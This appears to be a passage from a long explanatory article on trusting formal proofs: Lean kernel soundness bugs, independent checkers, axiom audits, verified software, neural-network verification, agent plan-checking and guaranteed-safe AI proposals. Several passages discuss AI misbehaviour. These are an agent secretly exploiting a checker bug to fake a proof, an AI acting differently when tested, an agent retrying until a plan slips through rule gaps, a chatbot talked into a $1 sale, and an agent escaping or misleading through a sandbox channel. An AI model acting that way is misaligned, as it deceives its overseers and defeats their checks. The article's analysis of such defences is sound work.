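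nanoda did perform the missing check, but it lacked a different one. Its developers had fixed that fault about a week before Gopinathan's report, and the copy that accepted the proof was older than the fix. The false proof was built to fit both gaps. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

Other bugs turned up around the same time. Three days before Kumar's proof appeared, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity, and the search led to six more fixes.

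*Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release notes of 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, and one fixes a possible soundness bug. The rest are precautions or fix faults with no known effect on soundness. The search for bugs continued, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August.

AI systems now write proofs that nobody reads, so some people have wondered whether an agent might secretly exploit a kernel bug instead of finding the proof it was asked for. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls this concern theoretical. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, and the apparent cases he knew of were publicity stunts. This is one developer's experience, and an exploit hidden in millions of lines could go unnoticed until another checker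 rejected it. But he is well placed to hear of such cases, and rechecking a proof protects against both deliberate exploits and accidents.

### Why a second checker still helps

If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one bad proof in a million will get past both. Real checkers don't fail at random like this, and an attacker can look for a proof that exploits a bug in each. Even so, the attacker needs a single proof that exploits two bugs instead of one.

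An outdated checker is much easier to exploit, because once developers publish a fix, anyone can read what was wrong. The patch notes for the Collatz bug, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), therefore advise people who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. If Kumar's proof had been checked with the latest nanoda, the two checkers would have disagreed.

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, is less impressed by second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published on 30 July, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes found in the search with OpenAI. This partly answers Paulson, although people found those mistakes by examining the kernel,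 not because nanoda had rejected somebody's proof.

Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. The Collatz bug was in the rules for complicated data types that are built into Lean's kernel. Proof assistants such as HOL Light construct these types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can make a proof fail but can't make a false theorem provable. The construction is tedious, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle, which he helped build, has had soundness bugs too. His argument also applies to Rocq, which has had several soundness bugs in its built-in rules for recursive functions.

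The two remedies can be combined. Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's logic, which should make new checkers easier to write. They have also made rechecking easier with a command, available since October, that exports a Lean project and checks it again in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage malicious code can do. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four other kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

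The five kernels are not five independent checks, though. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel's code and probably shares some of its bugs. It did share the Collatz bug. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, share a checking algorithm. A separate developer wrote nanoda, but separate developers can still misunderstand the same rule.

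Public tests help to find such mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena runs 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November, the official kernel got all of these right. lean4lean rejected every invalid proof but also seven valid ones, which is inconvenient but doesn't let invalid proofs through. Some of the newer checkers still accepted invalid proofs, so adding another checker isn't worth much unless somebody has tested it. The suite also can't test for kinds of invalid proof that nobody has thought of yet.

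### What an axiom listing reveals

Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof uses an earlier theorem whose proof is unfinished. Lean records each gap as an axiom, so a user can find it with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

According to Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three axioms are standard:

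- `propext` treats two statements that imply each other as equal.
- `Quot.sound` lets a user build a new type in which related objects count as equal.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one.

If the list includes `sorryAx`, something in the proof is unfinished. Any other unfamiliar axiom is an extra assumption the reader must judge. A name containing `_native` means that Lean ran compiled code to do a calculation and accepted the answer as an axiom. This is much faster than having the kernel work through every step, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base.

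Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The compiled version of a text-handling function disagreed with its logical definition on one extreme input. A proof that used both answers could reach a contradiction and then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with the usual blue check marks still appearing.

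The fault was in the library and its compiled code, not the kernel, which had correctly derived a false conclusion from a false axiom. That axiom was visible in the listing, so anyone who checked would have seen that the proof relied on native evaluation, though not that the calculation was wrong. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

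Axiom listings also need a version number, because they can change even when the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an article on a personal website, describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them. But under the newest release, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others depended on `Classical.choice`, which the site's published lists omitted. Lean's library had replaced an internal proof with one that used this axiom, but the theorems' statements didn't change. The more serious finding was that 13 of the site's descriptions overstated what the files proved, which no kernel could have caught.

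### A kernel proved consistent

Testing and rechecking can find bugs in a kernel, but a proof about the kernel can rule out whole classes of them. Breitner's first attempt was a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This could have shown that a particular proof was correct without requiring a general proof about the checker. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but he abandoned it because the extra work at each step made it too slow.

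His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it might accept, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. Claude models wrote both the checker and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it.

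Here, "proved consistent" means that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets each type as a set and each proof as a member of the set for its theorem. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`.

That argument has its own trusted base:

- The set theory must be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so the proof has to assume something of this kind.
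- The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a bug in that kernel could have let a mistake through.
- The compiler and runtime must turn con-leche's source code into a program that behaves as the source code specifies.

Most mathematicians would accept the assumption about set theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translates a version of that type theory back into ZFC with additional axioms. These assert the existence of inaccessible cardinals, infinities so large that ZFC can't prove there are any.

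Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that the two systems also prove the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who already trusts that set theory therefore takes no further risk on these statements by trusting Lean's logic, though the software that implements the logic could still have bugs.

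Relying on the official kernel to check the proof about con-leche is less of a problem than its apparent circularity suggests, because a kernel bug matters here only if the proof exploits it, by accident or by design. Other kernels can also check the proof. The Arena's tests include a large file called `con-leche`, apparently the checker's own code and proof, and nanoda accepts it.

De Moura expects any remaining faults in con-leche to be in Lean's compiler or runtime. To guard against such faults, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. If a bug in Lean's runtime made con-leche accept a bad proof, con-ron would probably reject it, because Rust has a different compiler and runtime. Running both checkers protects well against these bugs, but adds little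 protection if their shared assumption about set theory is wrong.

### Accepting a proof from someone you don't trust

The Lean Language Reference puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For both it recommends comparator, the tool that compares a proof with a statement supplied in advance. This is how it works:

1. The recipient writes a challenge file that contains the theorem but no proof.
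2. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles.
3. It exports the result and compares the theorem, including every definition the theorem uses, with the one in the challenge.
4. It rejects the solution if the proof uses any axiom that the recipient hasn't permitted.
5. It passes the exported proof to the kernel, or to several kernels if the recipient asks for them.

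The order of the steps matters. Reservoir's *Comparator* warns recipients not to compile the solution themselves beforehand, because malicious code in it could alter the challenge file. With the three standard axioms on the permitted list, step 4 would have stopped the Trail of Bits proof. But the Collatz bug and one of the other bugs fixed in August could get past comparator if Lean's kernel was the only one in use.

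Comparator still depends on its own code, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, and on at least one of the kernels rejecting a bad proof. The sandboxing tool has a known weakness that a later version of Linux is due to fix, and Reservoir's instructions include a workaround. Rechecking a large proof is also a practical problem for recipients. De Moura says the current method of rechecking with external kernels won't scale to the billion-line libraries that people in the Lean community have already proposed.

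### Faults outside the proofs

In the cases so far, a checker accepted something false, but users of verified software are more likely to encounter bugs in code that no theorem covers.

lean-zip, the verified version of zlib mentioned earlier, is a good example. AI wrote the library in Lean and proved it correct, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented in March with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems says that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. That is a strong guarantee about two functions, but the library also has code that opens archive files and extracts their contents.

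In April, the researcher behind *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and the documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up early because it believed the code had no bugs. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. They found two bugs, neither of them in code that the proofs covered:

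- The buffer overflow in Lean's runtime came from a sum that wrapped round, as in the faulty length check, so the runtime reserved far too little memory for an array. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug.
- The archive reader trusted a size given in the file, so a tiny file that claimed to be enormous made the program run out of memory and stop. Nobody had proved any theorems about the archive reader.

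The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is probably only partly due to the proofs, since Lean already prevents most memory errors in ordinary code. The fuzzing also mainly targeted crashes and memory errors, so it was a weak test of whether the output was correct, which is what the theorem is about.

The runtime bug affects more than compression, because checkers written in Lean use the same runtime. This is the kind of fault that con-ron is meant to guard against.

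Researchers had seen the same pattern in verified software written by people. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) that their developers had proved correct. Through testing and code review, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. They also looked for bugs in the verified protocols but found none. Most of the 16 bugs were where verified code interacted with unverified parts of the system, such as the code that sends messages over a network or saves data to disk. The developers had made wrong assumptions about how these parts behaved. A few bugs were in the specifications or the verification tools.

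In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues presented Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by generating random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They found more than 325 bugs this way, including some in the popular compilers GCC and LLVM. In CompCert, they found bugs in the front end, which was unverified at the time, but none in the verified optimisation stages. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisation stages.

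Both studies support verification, because the proofs worked where they applied and knowing where they stopped helped the testers decide where to look. A sensible tester would therefore spend most of their time on code the proofs don't cover, especially code that reads files, communicates over a network or calls the operating system.

### Questions for a "formally verified" announcement

Xena recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether another kernel accepts it. Announcements about verified software require a few more questions.

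1. What does the theorem state, and who has compared it with the requirement? A name such as "correct" or "secure" isn't an answer.
2. Is the proof about a copy of the program, its source code or the compiled program? If developers had to repair the program before the proof worked, ask whether users have the repaired version.
3. Which parts of the product have no theorem? For lean-zip, the answer included the code that opens archives.
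4. Which axioms, solver and models does the proof assume, and how has anyone tested them? Native evaluation should appear in the answer if the proof uses it.
5. Can outsiders rebuild the proof? Xena's author ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and told the company he couldn't vouch for it until he had seen it compile. He managed it after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
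6. Which kernels accepted the proof, in which versions, and how much code do they share? The official kernel and lean4lean together are weaker evidence than the official kernel and nanoda.
7. Has anyone fuzzed the finished product, including the unverified parts? If the developers haven't, an outsider with an AI agent can do it in a weekend.

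## Claims that an AI system itself is safe

Once a checker has accepted a proof about a program, it no longer matters whether a person or an AI wrote the program. Proving something about the AI itself is much harder. A company that calls its AI "formally verified" or "provably safe" could mean any of three things:

- Code that the AI wrote meets a specification.
- An action that the AI plans to take obeys a formal rule.
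- The AI will not cause harm.

Proof checkers and solvers can prove claims about code. A solver can also prove a claim about a planned action if someone has written the relevant rule in logic and the AI submits its plan before acting. No existing check can prove that an AI won't cause harm. Testing can refute that claim by finding one harmful act, but proving it would require a definition of harm and a model of everything the AI's output might affect.

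Researchers can already prove some narrower properties of the trained networks inside AI systems.

### Local robustness

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of multiplications and additions, using numbers called parameters that training has set. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a cat", so researchers often prove a property that doesn't need one. Local robustness means that small changes to an input x don't change the network's answer:

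label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

For pictures, the distance is usually the largest change to any pixel. The property then covers every picture that can be made from x by making its pixels slightly lighter or darker, which is far more than anyone could test. But it covers only pictures close to x, and it doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust.

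The network calculates a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose it labels the picture x as a cat. A verification tool calculates a limit on how far the cat score's lead over each other score could shrink if the picture changes by up to ε. It does this by passing ranges of values through the network, one layer at a time. If the cat score stays ahead of every other score even at these limits, the network is robust at x.

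The ranges can be much too wide. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Take a tiny network that calculates

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x from 0 to 1

The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound it, records only the smallest and largest value of each part. Each ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so this method gives the difference a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. But the difference could be −1 only if x were 0 in one place and 1 in the other at the same time.

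If the specification requires an output of at least −0.5, this bound can't prove that the requirement holds, even though every input satisfies it. A failed bound is therefore not a counterexample (an input that breaks the specification), so the tool should report "unknown".

Better tools track how values depend on the input. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is x, and x − x is 0. If x can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Those lines are always half a unit apart, so the difference between the two terms lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is enough to prove the specification. A tool can also split the problem into two cases. When x is negative, both terms are 0, and otherwise both are x, so the difference is always exactly 0.

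This splitting is called branch and bound. With many ReLUs, it runs into the same explosion of cases as symbolic execution does with many branches.

### The networks that tools work on

Developers of these tools compete every year. The 2025 contest had eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers set 3,618 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of the 2026 benchmarks:

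| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a controller | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Detecting aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Recognising images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| MalBeWare | Classifying malware | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 |
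| TinyImageNet | Recognising images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Recognising images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

The table shows what the organisers asked tools to verify, and a tool may run out of time on any of these problems. Even the largest network is small beside a language model. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16. Safety is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a controller, whose dangerous states engineers can write down. It would be sensible to prove that a chatbot keeps the same answer when a few words change, but that answer could still be harmful.

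The contest awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rerun each counterexample on the real network. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A wrong proof can therefore go unpenalised if no other tool finds a valid counterexample.

Rounding makes some of these disputes hard to settle. Many of the tools' methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. In earlier contests, the organisers allowed small violations of the specification, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its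 points, but the counterexample didn't count against another tool's proof.

Two researchers built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. AI has evidently made verifiers easier to write. Anyone can rerun vibecheck's counterexamples, but people who rely on its proofs have to trust its code.

### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

An LLM agent is far too large for these tools to verify, but its plans can be short enough to check. In the talk *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026), the programming-language designer Erik Meijer proposes that an agent write each plan as a small program, which a solver must approve before it runs. He wants agents to be presumed unsafe until proven safe, because letting an agent do something unsafe usually does more harm than stopping it from doing something safe.

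One of his examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. Under Meijer's scheme, the chatbot can't simply agree. It has to write a plan that sets out which deals it would make, and the dealer has to write rules that set a minimum price for each model. Let P be the set of deals the plan could make and R the set that the rules allow. The plan passes if P is a subset of R, or in other words if:

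no deal is in P but not in R

An SMT solver searches for such a deal. Here it finds the sale for $1, so the system discards the plan and prompts the agent for another.

The same kind of search can detect other problems. To prevent leaks, the solver looks for a path that could carry information from the user's keyboard to the web. To enforce permissions, it looks for a user who could act without authorisation. Meijer chose a simple logical language so that the solver can do this without the human help that Lean often needs. The scheme resembles Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code, with business rules in place of rules about memory.

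The solver can't enforce a rule that nobody has written. A rule setting a minimum price won't stop the chatbot from lying about a car's accident history. Someone also has to describe correctly what each of the agent's tools does. If a function is described as archiving files but actually deletes them, the solver will approve the wrong action. Rules for single actions can also miss combinations. An agent that may pay up to $100 at a time could make a thousand payments unless another rule limits the total.

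In Meijer's design, software also translates the user's request into logic, a step that causes many of the errors in Amazon's similar service. Meijer calls the check "watertight" because a model can't get a bogus proof past it. That is a fair description of the proof check, but not of the rules. He also points out that generating another plan takes almost no effort, which helps if the agent has made an honest mistake. But an agent that keeps trying until a plan passes may eventually find a gap in the rules. The talk gives examples rather than measurements, so we don't yet know how many useful plans the check would block.

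Physical actions are also difficult to check because the program has only sensor readings to go on. Meijer mentions someone whose agents were about to turn on the gas of a grill. A rule could keep the gas off unless a flame is burning, but if the flame sensor is stuck on "burning", a plan can satisfy the rule and still fill the patio with gas.

### The case for guaranteed safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want guarantees that extend to the physical world. Because even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, they would accept a design from an AI they don't trust, as long as it came with a proof of safety. If no proof exists, they argue, a hostile AI will very likely find a flaw to exploit.

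One proposal would extend proof-carrying code to machines. A computer chip would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. A terrorist who used AI to plan an attack would then face an obstacle at every stage, from designing a pathogen to buying the equipment.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy". They would use networks to discover useful algorithms, have AI rewrite these as ordinary code, and then prove that the code meets its specification. They want people to stay in charge of the specifications, with AI helping to make them complete.

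Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their approach has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's output affects the world, including what is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
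- **A verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and how other people might behave. The specification would include traffic rules and a ban on injuring people. While the car drives, a monitor would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and a backup system would take over if they didn't.

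Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a simulator that nobody understands, a model that human experts have audited, or one that somebody has proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. A verifier might run a few improvised tests or produce a proof short enough for a person to read.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough to show that powerful AI is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways round its precautions within a day. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the problem with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4%.

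The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Suppose someone has proved that a system is safe for n steps according to the world model, and that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The chance that the system stays safe is then at least:

(1 − ε)^n

If the model is wrong once in a thousand steps, this guarantees only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps safely. To guarantee 99%, the error rate has to be about one in 100,000. Engineers might be able to measure an error rate that low for a machine in a factory, but it is much harder when an adversary is looking for situations where the model is wrong, because past error rates may not predict future ones.

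### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, and that the link between the symbols and the world is usually the weak point. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The verification could rule out certain design errors, but it couldn't guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that no transistor in the computer would fail.

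Living things are even harder to model than spacecraft. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, someone would need to predict what any sequence might do in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critique published by FAR.AI, compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

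Even a perfect model would need data about the particular body or brain it was applied to. In 2024, researchers at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, since the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They propose estimating such facts from data and making cautious allowances for what is unknown.

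They have several replies to the broader objection that the world is too complicated to model.

**A model can allow for unpredictable behavior.** It can list everything a pedestrian might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof can cover the whole list. This works well if the list is short. But if the list includes jumping in front of the car at any moment, nobody can prove a moving car safe, and if it leaves that out, the proof won't cover a pedestrian who does it. Engineers face the same choice when they write an environment model for software, although a database, unlike a pedestrian, has written rules.

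**A dangerous AI needs good models too.** Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that sufficiently accurate models must then be possible. This is reasonable, but a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of human behaviour may have to sacrifice accuracy or clarity.

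Every approach relies on assumptions. A developer who relies on tests assumes that real use will resemble the tests, while a world model makes such assumptions explicit so that others can criticise them. This is a good reason to build even rough world models, but it doesn't make them accurate enough for a guarantee.

Engineers can also choose what to build, so they don't have to verify whatever already exists. For example, a synthesiser could refuse any sequence on a list of known pathogens, and proving that it does so wouldn't require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proofs of this kind as an early goal. This would be a useful safeguard, but it would prove only that the machine can't make anything on the list, not that it can't make anything harmful.

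### Defining harm

Writing the specification is a separate problem, because even a perfect simulation of the future wouldn't settle which outcomes count as harmful. Suppose a chatbot has to avoid misleading people. A rule against false statements wouldn't be enough, because a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. The chatbot also can't know whether the person who asked for the photograph will use it in a history lesson or a political advert.

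Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and that people dispute the borderline cases. They also warn against replacing it with something easier to measure. A measure that normally tracks harm can stop tracking it once a powerful system works to keep the measure low. If a company measured harm by counting complaints, for instance, its chatbot could lower the count without reducing harm by making it difficult to complain.

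Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make progress. People can write narrower rules for particular uses, or use several definitions of harm at once. AI can propose specifications and find cases where two of them conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, because most of them require a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. That is largely true, but people using those approaches don't usually claim to offer a guarantee, so an imperfect definition weakens their claims less.

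### Which machine does the proof describe?

A customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser also needs to know that the proof describes the machine in the laboratory, because the manufacturer may have changed a component or someone may have tampered with the machine. Checking this is even harder for customers who use a chatbot over the internet, because they can't inspect the computer that answers them. Critics conclude that such proofs would require constant physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to welcome.

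Tegmark and Omohundro propose solving this with hardware that checks proofs itself and reveals any tampering. But someone would have to verify that hardware and persuade manufacturers around the world to use it. If only some used it, people with dangerous plans could buy from the others.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was its original director. The programme began in 2024 to demonstrate AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

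Dalrymple has since stopped the programme's £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for this work, and the money went to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

His successor, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

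According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned second round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls or depends on physical processes. First-round projects can finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Eight new projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents.

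ARIA says it made this change because AI had advanced faster than it expected, secure software had become urgent, and its assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available had turned out to be wrong. A critic might still take the change as an admission that the physical world was too hard to model. Ammann still lists energy grids, transport and clinical trials among possible later applications, and ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, many of which could help model such systems. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, so it may never test the original idea on a large physical system.

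Ammann accepts part of the critics' case. As AI takes over finding proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann's plan funds better ways for people to examine them. Ammann also acknowledges that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system they are using. The plan leaves open how much this work will still depend on the AI itself being reliable.

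### What cheaper proofs have changed

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said the two really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. They predicted that AI would soon do both quickly and on a large scale. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries and DeepMind's proofs about Signal show that they were right about software.

These results weaken one argument that critics made in 2024, which was that proofs about real machines would be so valuable that someone would already have produced them if they were practical. Proofs about ordinary software were valuable for decades but stayed rare, mainly because they took so much skilled work. The lack of a proof about real machines in 2024 was therefore weaker evidence against their practicality than it seemed, at least for systems that people already knew how to model.

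But the critics' main argument still holds. They expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with world models and specifications. Anthropic's theorems rest on models of a processor and of Linux, both of which people designed and documented. Nobody has a comparable model of a human body or an electorate, and proving theorems faster doesn't provide one. Easier proofs also haven't produced a guarantee about a large language model's behaviour.

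Making proofs easier to produce helps AI safety most where a specification doesn't have to mention harm, as with a sandbox for an AI agent. "Nothing inside can send data out except through this channel" is a claim about code, so it can be proved in the same way as claims about other programs. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* proposes similar proofs for the software that AI runs on, including the parts that control access and keep programs out of each other's memory. Galois sells this kind of work, but there is some independent evidence that it can succeed. In an earlier US defence programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

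A proof that a sandbox confines an AI agent to a permitted channel would hold whatever the agent was trying to do, and people could check it without understanding the agent. It would depend on the hardware matching the model used in the proof, and on nobody giving the agent another way out. It also wouldn't cover anything sent through the permitted channel. The sandbox could work as specified and still let the agent send an engineer a convincing but dangerous recommendation, which the engineer then follows.
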